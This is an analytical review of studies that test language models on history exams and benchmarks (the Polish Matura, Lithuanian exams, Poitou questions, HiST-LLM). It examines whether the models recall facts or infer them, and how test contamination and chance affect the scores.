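Pupils match each extract to a country, then say which document is the oldest and give reasons. The answer is A, the US Constitution of 1787, which predates Poland's Constitution of 3 May 1791 and the French constitution of 1795.

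Both Gemini models and Grok 4 earned the mark for the oldest document in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 earned it once. The other four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest overall score. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the models recognised the documents but failed to put them in order.

Missing facts are a very unlikely explanation. The dates are in many encyclopedias and textbooks, and any of these models would almost certainly give them if asked directly. The actual cause is less clear. To earn the mark, an answer must make the right choice and justify it by referring to the sources, so a model could choose A and still score zero. The study quotes none of the failed answers, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

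### Two kinds of error

Of the 2,688 short answers, 215 (8%) scored zero. Trzoss and colleagues found two recurring errors in these answers. In what they call source decontextualization, a model reasons from a source's content without considering who wrote it and when. In temporal disorientation, a model identifies the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order. The researchers conclude that on the hardest questions, models lack "historically situated reasoning" rather than facts.

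Their main example of source decontextualization is question 7 of the 2024 paper, the hardest of all for the models. The models had to identify which of two extracts from a chronicle describes later events. Six of the eight failed in every attempt. Trzoss and colleagues say the models compared the contents of the extracts when they should have considered the author's context.

That year's marking scheme, *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań* (2024), does not support this reading, because its answer depends on recognising the events. Extract A is about Henry V of Germany, who invaded Poland to restore Duke Bolesław Wrymouth's brother Zbigniew to power. Extract B is about King Bolesław the Bold's quarrel with Bishop Stanisław, several decades earlier. A model that cannot recognise these stories in a medieval chronicle will probably fail, however well it handles sources. Pupils also found the question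 hard, with a success rate of 22%.

The example of temporal disorientation is question 22 of the 2025 paper, which asks whether one source describes the fate of the army that the treaty in the other source created. The treaty is the Sikorski–Mayski agreement of 1941, which led to the formation of General Anders's army. The other source concerns the Battle of Lenino in 1943, where a different Polish force, under communist control, fought beside the Red Army, so the answer is no. Both Polish forces were formed in the Soviet Union, and a model that only loosely associates these names could easily confuse them, through poor recall as much as poor reasoning.

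Models do worse on Polish history than on world history, which is some evidence against the researchers' view. The world history questions also ask pupils to compare sources and put events in order, so if poor reasoning were the whole problem, models should lose about as many marks on them.

So poor reasoning is a plausible explanation for the constitutions question, but weak knowledge explains the other two at least as well.

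### Could the models have seen the answers?

The exam papers and their marking schemes are online, so the models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues point out that scores varied only modestly between years, although the 2023 paper had been online the longest. They also argue that memorised answers would have helped with the hardest questions, on which the models scored low. But this shows only that the models had not memorised the answers to those questions.

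Release dates provide another check for contamination. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025, so it cannot have trained on the paper that pupils sat that May. It scored 86% on that paper, compared with 90% on the 2023 paper and 91% on the 2024 paper. Contamination could explain this small drop, but the 2025 paper may instead have suited the models less well, since the newer Grok 4.20 also dropped, from 92% in 2024 to 87% in 2025.

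Contamination probably affects the overall scores more than the gap between Polish and world history. Both kinds of question appear in the same exam papers and marking schemes, so a model that had memorised a marking scheme should do better on both.

### The Lithuanian exam

An earlier study of models that are now old found a clearer weakness in national history. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) used 550 multiple-choice questions from Lithuanian history exams. A question counted as national if it mentioned Lithuania, a Lithuanian historical figure, or a state that had included or occupied Lithuania, such as the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth or the Soviet Union after 1940. The rest counted as general history. One national question asks which language the Third Statute of Lithuania was written in. The answer is Ruthenian,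 and the wrong options are Lithuanian, Polish and Latin.

The researchers used GPT-4o and the translation program DeepL to translate the questions into English, and then from English into seven other languages. For each language, native speakers compared 100 translated questions with the English versions. On average, they approved 77% and found problems in the rest.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, where guessing would score 25%.

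| Model | National, in Lithuanian | General, in Lithuanian | National, in English | General, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 93 | 90 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74 | 87 | 80 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 84 | 78 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 63 | 57 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 49 | 64 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 35 | 50 | 66 |

In English, GPT-4o scores only 2 points lower on the national questions than on the others. The gap is 7 to 10 points for the two models of about 70 billion parameters and 16 to 19 points for the three smallest. Judging by the combined scores, the two groups of questions were about equal in size, with about 275 in each. At that size, a gap of 10 points is too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 2 points is not.

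The deficit almost disappears when the two smallest models answer in Lithuanian, evidently because their Lithuanian is so weak that they do badly on both Lithuanian and general history. Qwen2.5 7B answered 83% of the general questions correctly in English but only 49% in Lithuanian, a drop that must be mostly due to language. Testing only in Lithuanian would have missed a 19-point deficit.

The rule for dividing the questions may make the deficit look smaller than it is. A question about Soviet politics in the 1980s counts as Lithuanian, although people all over the world have written about that subject.

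Kostiuk and colleagues expected neighbouring languages to help because the region shares a history, but they found little support for this. Most models did no better on Lithuanian history in Latvian or Estonian than in English. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra training in Swedish, Norwegian and Danish scored 43% on national questions in Swedish, while the ordinary version scored 47%.

### Questions about a French region

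The oldest of these studies, *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage (LLM)* (Chartier, Dakkoune and colleagues, 2024), tested ten models from 2023 on the history of a single region, Poitou in western France. A team of historians and computer scientists at Poitiers wrote 62 questions about the battles of Poitiers in 732 and 1356, the third of the French Wars of Religion, the siege of La Rochelle in 1627–28, and crafts in the early modern period. They varied the wording, asked everything twice and marked all 5,360 answers by hand.

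Chartier and colleagues marked the answers strictly. For the site of the battle of 1356, "Nouaillé-Maupertuis" was correct, "near Poitiers" only partly correct, and "in the west of France" too vague to be useful. Overall, 33.6% of the answers were correct, and 52.7% were at least partly correct. GPT-4 did best with 54.3%, and Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 4.1%. Models that answered one wording of a question correctly sometimes failed on another. When the researchers asked how many battles took place in the "guerres de Rohan", the Huguenot rebellions of the 1620s, every model except Google's Bard mentioned Tolkien's Middle-earth, where Rohan is a kingdom.

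The results by topic only partly match what differences in coverage would predict. Models correctly answered 18% of the questions about crafts and between 36% and 41% of those on each of the other topics. Some craft questions are very local, such as one about when the forge at Verrières began, but others are broad questions about village economies that need long answers. Chartier and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of assembling such answers. They had expected the battles of the third war of religion to be less well known than the others, but the models did about as well on that war as on the siege of La Rochelle.

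These questions cannot show whether models do worse on one country's history than on history in general, because the test includes no general history questions for comparison. Chartier's team published another benchmark, HiBenchLLM, in 2025. Trzoss and colleagues cite it as confirming that models do worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including French content.

### What a national deficit shows about coverage

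A gap between a model's scores on national and general questions in the same exam is better evidence about training-data coverage than a low score alone, because poor Polish or frequent refusals would usually lower both scores. Limited training data about the country is a natural explanation for the gap, but none of these studies rules out other explanations.

Exams cover the home country in detail and the rest of the world in outline. The world history questions on the 2025 Matura cover the US Constitution, the American Civil War and the Treaty of Versailles, all famous subjects. The answer to one of the Polish history questions depends on whether Poland began building the port of Gdynia before the coup of May 1926. Models would probably do worse on the more detailed half of such an exam in any country.

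One check would be to give the same models an American exam. If they did worse on American history than on world history, despite the large amount of text about the United States, at least part of the Polish gap would come from how examiners choose questions. A larger gap for Poland than for the United States would be much better evidence that the training data covers Polish history thinly.

A model can also be weaker on national history without showing a clear gap if the test is easy for it. Suppose thin coverage halves a model's odds of answering a national question correctly. A model that scores 70% on world history would then score 54% on national history, but one that scores 98% would still score 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be weaker on Polish history than on world history, with the Matura too easy for them to show it. GPT-4o may likewise have a weakness that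 the Lithuanian exam was too easy to show. It had almost no deficit on that exam's multiple-choice questions, but it was among the six models with a deficit on the Matura, where most questions require a written answer.

School exams also test only the best-covered part of a country's history, because their questions come from a syllabus that textbooks and revision websites repeat. A model could get full marks on the Matura and still be unable to answer any question about the cases that the court at Lublin heard during the sejm of 1569. If an answer is wrong, the score alone doesn't show whether the model failed to encode the fact or encoded it but failed to recall it.

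All three studies concern European countries. Outside Europe, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Chinese imperial examination, but to test professional-level historical reasoning. The Matura results should not be taken as typical of countries with much less text about them. Models did so badly on recent events in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that a Congolese history exam might well produce a much larger deficit than the Polish one, even for the best models.

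## How can a test tell inference from recall?

A model that correctly puts the US Constitution before the Polish one may have compared two dates, or it may have learned the order from a textbook. A tester can ask for something the model is unlikely to have stored, or try to find out where its answer came from. Researchers have written questions that combine facts no document brings together, altered familiar questions, traced answers to training documents, and trained models only on old text. Few of these tests concern history, but a historian could adapt most of them.

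### What score should a tester expect?

Suppose a model recalls the date of one event 90% of the time and the date of a less famous event 60% of the time, independently. It compares the dates perfectly when it knows both, and otherwise guesses. It knows both dates 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time, so its expected score on before-or-after questions is:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77

A tester can measure the 90% and the 60% by asking for each date separately, then see whether the before-or-after questions really score 77%.

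Small differences in score mean little, because with 100 questions chance alone can move the score by about 8 points either way. Recall of the two dates is also unlikely to be independent, because a model that knows the obscure date will usually know the famous one too. Depending on the overlap, the model could know both dates for 50% to 60% of the pairs, which gives expected scores from 75% to 80%.

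A score well above 80% suggests that the model has information besides the two exact dates. It may have stored the order of the events, or it may only have a rough idea of when the less famous one happened. In this example, the model knows exactly one of the two dates 42% of the time. If a rough idea of the other date lets it answer 70% of those questions correctly, its score rises to 85% without any stored order. Thinking can also raise the score because it helps models recall dates, so the tester should use the same thinking setting for both kinds of question.

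A score well below 75% suggests that the model often fails to use dates it can recall, as may have happened with the constitutions on the Matura. It could also mean that the dates are harder to recall when the question mentions two events.

A stricter test keeps only the pairs for which the model gave both dates correctly when asked for each one separately. A model that compares dates well should then score close to 100%, and guessing hardly matters. But a model could also get that score by repeating an order it had learned along with the dates.

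### Facts that no document brings together

Testers can rarely prove that no training document mentions two real events together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They always put the two facts in separate documents, then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

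The models usually answered correctly when they could write out their steps. They must have inferred these answers, because no document contained them. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they recalled the individual facts almost perfectly.

Forbidding a model to think before it answers tests whether it can combine facts without writing down the intermediate step. This ability matters less to someone asking a chatbot about history, since the chatbot can usually think first. Forbidding thinking does not make a test any better at excluding memorised answers, but it does help with interpreting short answers. If a model cannot combine two facts without writing, a correct immediate answer probably came from memory or luck.

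But when models answer without writing out their reasoning, results depend heavily on how they learned the facts. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two invented facts this way if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it was right about 20% of the time, compared with about 65% when the question named the real item, such as Scala.

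*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) narrowed this gap by changing how the invented facts entered the model's weights. On the same kind of question, accuracy rose from 17% with standard extra training to 49%. Given what the model knew about the real things, it could have reached at most about 67%. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers had taught the facts, so a model's failure to combine invented facts is weak evidence that it cannot combine facts it learned in the ordinary way.

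A test can also combine real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, asks questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) It also asks who won a Nobel Prize in 1900 plus some number, where the model has to work out the number from another fact. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

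Without thinking, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly when the question was followed by meaningless filler (the numbers from 1 to 300). Users cannot turn off Gemini 3 Pro's thinking, so the author wrote the start of each reply for it and counted any reply that came back with thinking as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes thought without the service showing it. Claude Opus 4, whose thinking can be turned off, got 31% and 7%, so Gemini is not the only evidence of improvement since GPT-4.

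Small models can fail such questions even when they don't have to recall anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, said that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely beat the 33% expected from guessing when they had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a similar exercise in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. It answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt included tables containing all the facts and repeated both the question and the tables. A test that used only small models would have underestimated what larger ones can do.

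Unlikely combinations of events are good for ruling out stored answers, but they make odd history questions. If people want to compare two events, somebody has usually already done so, even if only in a timeline. A tester could pair a verdict from the Lublin court books with an event in another country, but the model would probably lack one of the dates.

### Taking away the right option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed a method that takes much less work and can be used with existing multiple-choice tests. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that had only learned to associate a question with its original answer could no longer select that answer.

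They tried this with 16 models on two sets of questions. MMLU is a public set covering 57 subjects, and UNED-Access 2024 is an unpublished set of Spanish university-entrance questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that six of the models answered correctly, with each set in its original language.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | UNED-Access, original | UNED-Access, altered |
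|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memory, and that those trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, rely on it less.

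However, the size of the drop does not measure memorisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was evidently avoiding "None of the other answers". That option is seldom correct in ordinary tests, and a model may have learned this. A model that never chose it would score zero on the altered questions, even if it had found every original answer by reasoning.

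In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on two versions of multiple-choice questions. One version replaced the right option with "none of the above", and the other kept the right option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one. Replacing the right option lowered accuracy sharply, while adding the extra option made little difference. Writing out their reasoning reduced the drop for some models but did not remove it.

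This shows that an extra option does not confuse the models, but not that they had memorised the answers, because a model that always ignores "none of the above" would produce the same pattern.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that most models lost between 2 and 15 points when the correct answer was missing. The model it examined more closely used "none of the above" as it should, rarely choosing it when a right option was available and tending to choose it when its reasoning led to an answer that was not listed. But *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that in about 29% of outputs from a Gemma model and 14% from a Llama model, the model failed to choose "none of the above" or "something else" when it should have, and kept recalculating to try to reach one of the listed numbers. Such errors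 lower the score even when the original reasoning was correct.

A more basic problem is that, on factual history questions, the altered test mostly separates recall from recognition. Suppose a question asks for the year of the Union of Lublin, and the options are 1413, 1501, 1596 and "none of the others". A model that recalls 1569 can reject the three years and choose the last option. It needs to recall the date without seeing it, but it hardly needs to infer anything.

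### Changing the names and dates

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) altered whole documents. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten versions of every document with invented names, numbers and dates, keeping the events in the same order and the totals consistent. Some questions require only copying a detail from the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or other inference.

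A model that works only from the document should do equally well on both versions. All nine models did worse with the invented details, though usually not by much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

If the models had skipped the reasoning and answered from memory, their wrong answers should often have matched the real-world facts. Among reasoning questions whose answers had changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers matched them, so the models very rarely gave a remembered fact in place of the one in the document.

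Tighidet and colleagues suggest that the models did worse because familiar names and facts help them reason in some less direct way. But all nine models also got worse at copying altered details out of the text, which takes no reasoning, and for seven of them the drop on copying questions was within 2.5 points of the drop on reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may therefore just be harder to process. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are better evidence for an effect on reasoning, since it lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions and only 3.1 on copying.

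Accuracy was lowest when about half of the real details had been replaced with invented ones, and partly recovered when all of them had. A half-altered document contradicts what a model learned in training about the people and places whose names were left unchanged. A test of inference about Poland should therefore probably change every name in the passage, including country names, and not just the year of the Union of Lublin.

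This design gives good control over what the model could have stored. However, because the test supplies all the facts, it can show that a model draws sound conclusions from a passage, but not that the model would have found the relevant facts by itself.

### How much can contamination raise a score?

A recall test is meant to ask about facts that may be in the training corpus, so only a copy of the test itself, such as a published exam with its marking scheme, contaminates it. Any document that states the conclusion contaminates an inference test, even if the document's author didn't know about the test. For example, a timeline that lists the Union of Lublin before the Battle of Lepanto contaminates an inference question about their order, but not a recall question about either date.

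If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions, answers all of those correctly and scores *s* on the rest, its overall score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*. Memorising a fifth of the before-or-after questions in the earlier example would raise the model's score from 77% to about 82%. A rough sense of the dates could produce the same rise, so the score alone would not reveal the contamination.

Searching the training corpus for the test questions helps only partly, because few developers publish their corpora and searches for matching phrases can miss reworded questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that reworded questions can raise scores while going undetected by such searches. Release dates help when a test is newer than the model, as with the 2025 Matura and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but they don't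 help with conclusions that historians published long ago.

Another way to check is to use a private test. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that models' scores dropped more on MMLU than on the unpublished UNED-Access questions, and they take this as a sign of contamination. But the difference is only 7 percentage points, and the two tests cover different subjects at different levels. Models also lost half of their score on the questions that had never been public, so contamination with the test itself cannot be the main cause of the drop.

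They also say that scores fell more in the original language than in translation, as one would expect if models had seen the originals. Their averages show the reverse. On MMLU, written in English, models lost 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, written in Spanish, they lost 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are tiny and do not support the idea that models had memorised the original wording.

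### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Ruis and colleagues examined the training data directly. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more or less in training. This avoids retraining the model without each document in turn.

The researchers took five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the training data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was when the Beinecke Library, which holds Yale's rare books, opened. The reasoning questions were all mathematical and involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving a simple equation.

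The 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though the researchers also counted answers they could piece together from several documents.

Documents that showed how to solve a problem had more influence on the models' answers to the reasoning questions. For the slope questions, many of these documents contained the formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. One would expect this if the models had learned a method and applied it to new numbers.

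The sample was only a small part of the training data, so it probably lacked some influential documents and may have lacked the answers to the reasoning questions. In a partial search of the sample, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. The absence of complete answers from the top 500 is therefore not very surprising. The low ranking of documents containing the individual steps is better evidence, because they were in the sample and still had little influence.

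The same method could help show whether a model recalled or inferred the order of the Union of Lublin and Lepanto. If a timeline with both events had the most influence on the answer, the model probably recalled the order. If the most influential documents each gave the date of only one event, the model more likely inferred the order. But outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models. Even for the developers, ranking every document in the corpus by its influence on one answer would take about as much computing as training the model.

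The wider inferences that historians make would be even harder to trace. Every slope question uses the same formula, but there is none for deciding how far to trust an anonymous reporter's remark about the food money of the Podlasie envoys. A model might draw on thousands of documents in which historians weigh testimony, each with very little influence on the answer. Ruis and colleagues did not test this kind of reasoning.

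Wang and colleagues looked for a similar distinction in models' internal states. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's state just before it answered. With Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier beat a baseline, which always picked the most common option, by 69 points on a set of science facts but by only 11 on mathematics questions. This fits the idea that a recalled answer is available immediately while an inferred one takes further computation. But the advantage was 22 points on a second set of factual questions and 18 on a set of logic puzzles, so this measure could not be used to reliably classify a single answer as recalled or inferred.

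### Models trained only on old text

A model trained on nothing written after 1913 cannot recall the First World War. If it correctly answered a question about the war, it must have inferred or guessed the answer. In practice, such models contain little knowledge of the history before their cutoff, and some later text tends to get into the training data.

For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. They then trained the model to follow instructions using answers that also came from old documents, because answers written by a modern model would have brought in modern knowledge.

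They then took events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries and asked each model what it knew about them. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the correct year and some correct information not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year. The table shows the percentage of events each model recalled from before and after the end of its training text.

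| Model | Text ends | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TypewriterLM's recall is poor even for events that its training data should cover, though the choice of test events may make its recall look better or worse than it is. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, removed events that it could not date itself and marked the answers. The test therefore favours events that are well known today, which may not be the ones people wrote about most before 1913.

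The leakage figures correspond to about one event (strict) or seven (relaxed) out of 1,168. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, which concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the filter.

Low leakage is less reassuring in a model that recalls so little. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 1.6% (0.1/6.2) to 3% (0.6/20.3) of the later events were in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in very few documents, which makes it harder to recall.

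Even a tiny leak of later text into the training data matters if the aim is to prove inference, because it would explain the surprising correct answers. Talkie-1930, for example, correctly identified who was US president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to stop in 1930. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York by 1930, so the model could conceivably have guessed, but a leak is much more likely.

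A model trained on old text may also fail a reasoning test because the language is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues took everyday questions about what happens next in a situation and rewrote them in the style of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. With better models and cleaner corpora, this design could test historical inference well, but current models are mainly useful for studying the language and outlook of their period.

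In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) draw 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, so that they can test both old-text and modern models. Some questions require the model to give facts or draw conclusions from information in a period textbook. Others require it to write as a particular kind of person would have at the time.

One question asks how a nationalist Indian historian writing in 1922 would have judged Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The historian wrote that Indians had taken the lead before Macaulay wrote his memorandum. One of the wrong answers is an extract from a British government report of 1882, which gives Macaulay the credit. A model that has learned only the most common account is likely to answer incorrectly.

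Modern models may have read these books, although the researchers avoided well-known authors. To check, they chose 16 of the books, masked 60 names that a reader could not work out from the context, and asked four models, including GPT-5.4, to fill them in. The models failed all 240 times. The researchers then offered the names as multiple-choice options and compared each model's success with its benchmark scores for the same book. They found no relationship (a correlation of −0.014).

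This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the books word for word, but weaker evidence about whether they had learned the books' arguments. A model that cannot supply a minor name may still have learned what nationalist historians thought of Macaulay, from this book or from others like it. Underwood and colleagues also think it is too late to create a truly secret test from historical texts, because the supply is finite and much of it is already public. They suggest that researchers instead leave the source books out of training, which would make the test much cleaner for models trained that way.

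### Do history scores collapse on cleaner tests?

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five tests of models' historical abilities. The review reports that scores collapse as the tests move from contaminated to uncontaminated questions, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns, but that even the best of them cannot yet reason historically.

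Comparing results from separate tests gives only weak evidence that question format affects performance, because the tests also differ in difficulty and in the models that took them. If an older model does badly on specialist open-ended questions and a newer one does well on multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, format may explain little of the difference. Studies that keep more of these factors constant give mixed results.

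Contamination seems to matter least for strong models. GPT-4o scored 84% on both the public MMLU and the private UNED-Access questions, and o3-mini did slightly better on the private set. Strong models can therefore do well on a test they have not seen, though contamination may still have raised their MMLU scores if the private questions were easier.

There is better evidence for a gap between Western and global history. In TiEBe, the same models did much worse on recent events in some countries than on those in the United States, although the questions were generated in the same way. Regional differences were smaller on HiST-LLM, a test of expert-level world history.

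Open-ended questions are often harder too. Underwood and colleagues showed models their own poor answers beside better ones, and models trained to reason could usually tell that theirs were worse, so they evidently recognised good answers they had failed to produce. Yet the best models scored close to full marks on the Matura's Polish history questions, many of which are open-ended, so an open format does not by itself make scores fall sharply.

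Even where scores do fall, weak reasoning may not be the cause, because each of these changes makes recall harder. Uncontaminated questions exclude answers that the model has memorised, questions about less-covered countries involve facts that it is less likely to have stored, and open-ended questions require it to produce facts that it might recognise on a list but not recall. Before attributing a low score to weak reasoning, a tester would have to check that the model could recall the facts that each question requires.

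## Can models make the inferences that historians make from incomplete evidence?

Historians often have to decide whether something existed when no surviving source mentions it directly. Models did poorly on the largest test of this ability, from 2024, but its scores combine several problems. A newer test, which historians also took, suggests that many of the errors come from missing detail.

### A question about battle axes

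*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) builds its test from the Seshat Global History Databank, which scholars and research assistants have been compiling since 2011. It uses about 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, most of them between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each data point records whether a society had a certain trait, such as writing, shields or public markets, and cites the scholarship behind the decision.

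The model has to choose one of four answers. "Present" and "absent" mean that the evidence bears directly on the trait. "Inferred present" and "inferred absent" mean that direct evidence is thin or missing, but indirect evidence suggests that the trait was present or absent.

One question is whether Magadha, a kingdom in northern India, had battle axes between 450 and 605 CE. The answer is "inferred present". The evidence comes from Xuanzang, a Chinese monk who travelled in India in the seventh century and reported that some of King Harsha's infantry carried battle axes and had drilled with them for generations. Harsha came to the throne just after this period, so the report is not direct evidence about it, but generations of drill would reach back into it. To infer the answer from this evidence, a model has to recall the report, take its date into account, and conclude that the axes were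 likely but not proven. A model could also give the same answer by assuming that most armies had axes.

Hauser and colleagues gave the models this question and three others on warfare as worked examples. Some of the examples for other topics show how hard it can be to separate evidence from inference. Fasting in the rituals of Tokugawa Japan is "inferred absent" because the sources don't mention it, while risk of death in the rituals of the Akkadian Empire is "absent" because a detailed source doesn't mention it. Both are arguments from silence, so a model could reason sensibly about both and still get one wrong. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the data points, although the Seshat team expects review to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

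The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. As printed in the paper, the general instructions use B for "absent" and D for "inferred absent", but in the questions B is "inferred present" and D is "absent". The worked examples use the same letters as the questions, so the models probably did too, at least most of the time.

### Correcting the scores for chance

A model that always answered "present" would get 47% of the questions right without knowing any history. Hauser and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct answers in each of the four answer categories. Always answering "present" scores 100% in one category and 0% in the other three, for a balanced accuracy of 25%, the same as random guessing.

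They also scored the models with only two categories, present and absent, where guessing gives 50%. To compare the two versions, they rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100%:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

For GPT-4 Turbo this gives (46.0 − 25)/75 = 28% with four choices and (60.0 − 50)/50 = 20% with two. The table shows all seven models, which the researchers tested in August 2024. The raw accuracy figures are from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page.

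| Model | Raw accuracy (%) | Four choices, balanced | Four choices, corrected | Two choices, balanced | Two choices, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.0 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 44.7 | 26.3 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2 | 40.8 | 21.1 | 62.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.7 | 39.5 | 19.4 | 62.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.0 | 39.0 | 18.7 | 60.2 | 20.5 |
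| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.4 | 35.6 | 14.1 | 57.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 33.6 | 11.5 | 57.6 | 15.2 |

Llama 3.1 70B had the highest raw accuracy, and two models scored lower than they would have by always answering "present". On balanced accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo scored five points higher than Llama.

Scores drop from around 60% with two choices to around 40% with four, mostly because guessing is less likely to be right with four. After correcting for guessing, five of the seven models still do slightly better with two choices, by 2 to 6 points, so telling evidence from inference probably adds some difficulty for them. GPT-4o does equally well on both versions, and GPT-4 Turbo does worse with two choices. GPT-4o also chose the two "inferred" answers much more often than they were correct, which suggests that its answers reflected a different level of caution from the coders'.

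More seriously, the models often could not tell whether a trait had existed at all. The best model scored 63.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The corrected scores don't reliably measure the share of questions a model can answer without guessing. If GPT-4 Turbo had answered 28% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed evenly at the rest, it should have scored at least 28 + 72/2 = 64% with two choices, but it scored 60%. It may have learned some false information that made it do worse than guessing on some questions. Or the gap may come from how the researchers treated answers such as "inferred present" when they calculated the two-choice score, which the paper doesn't explain.

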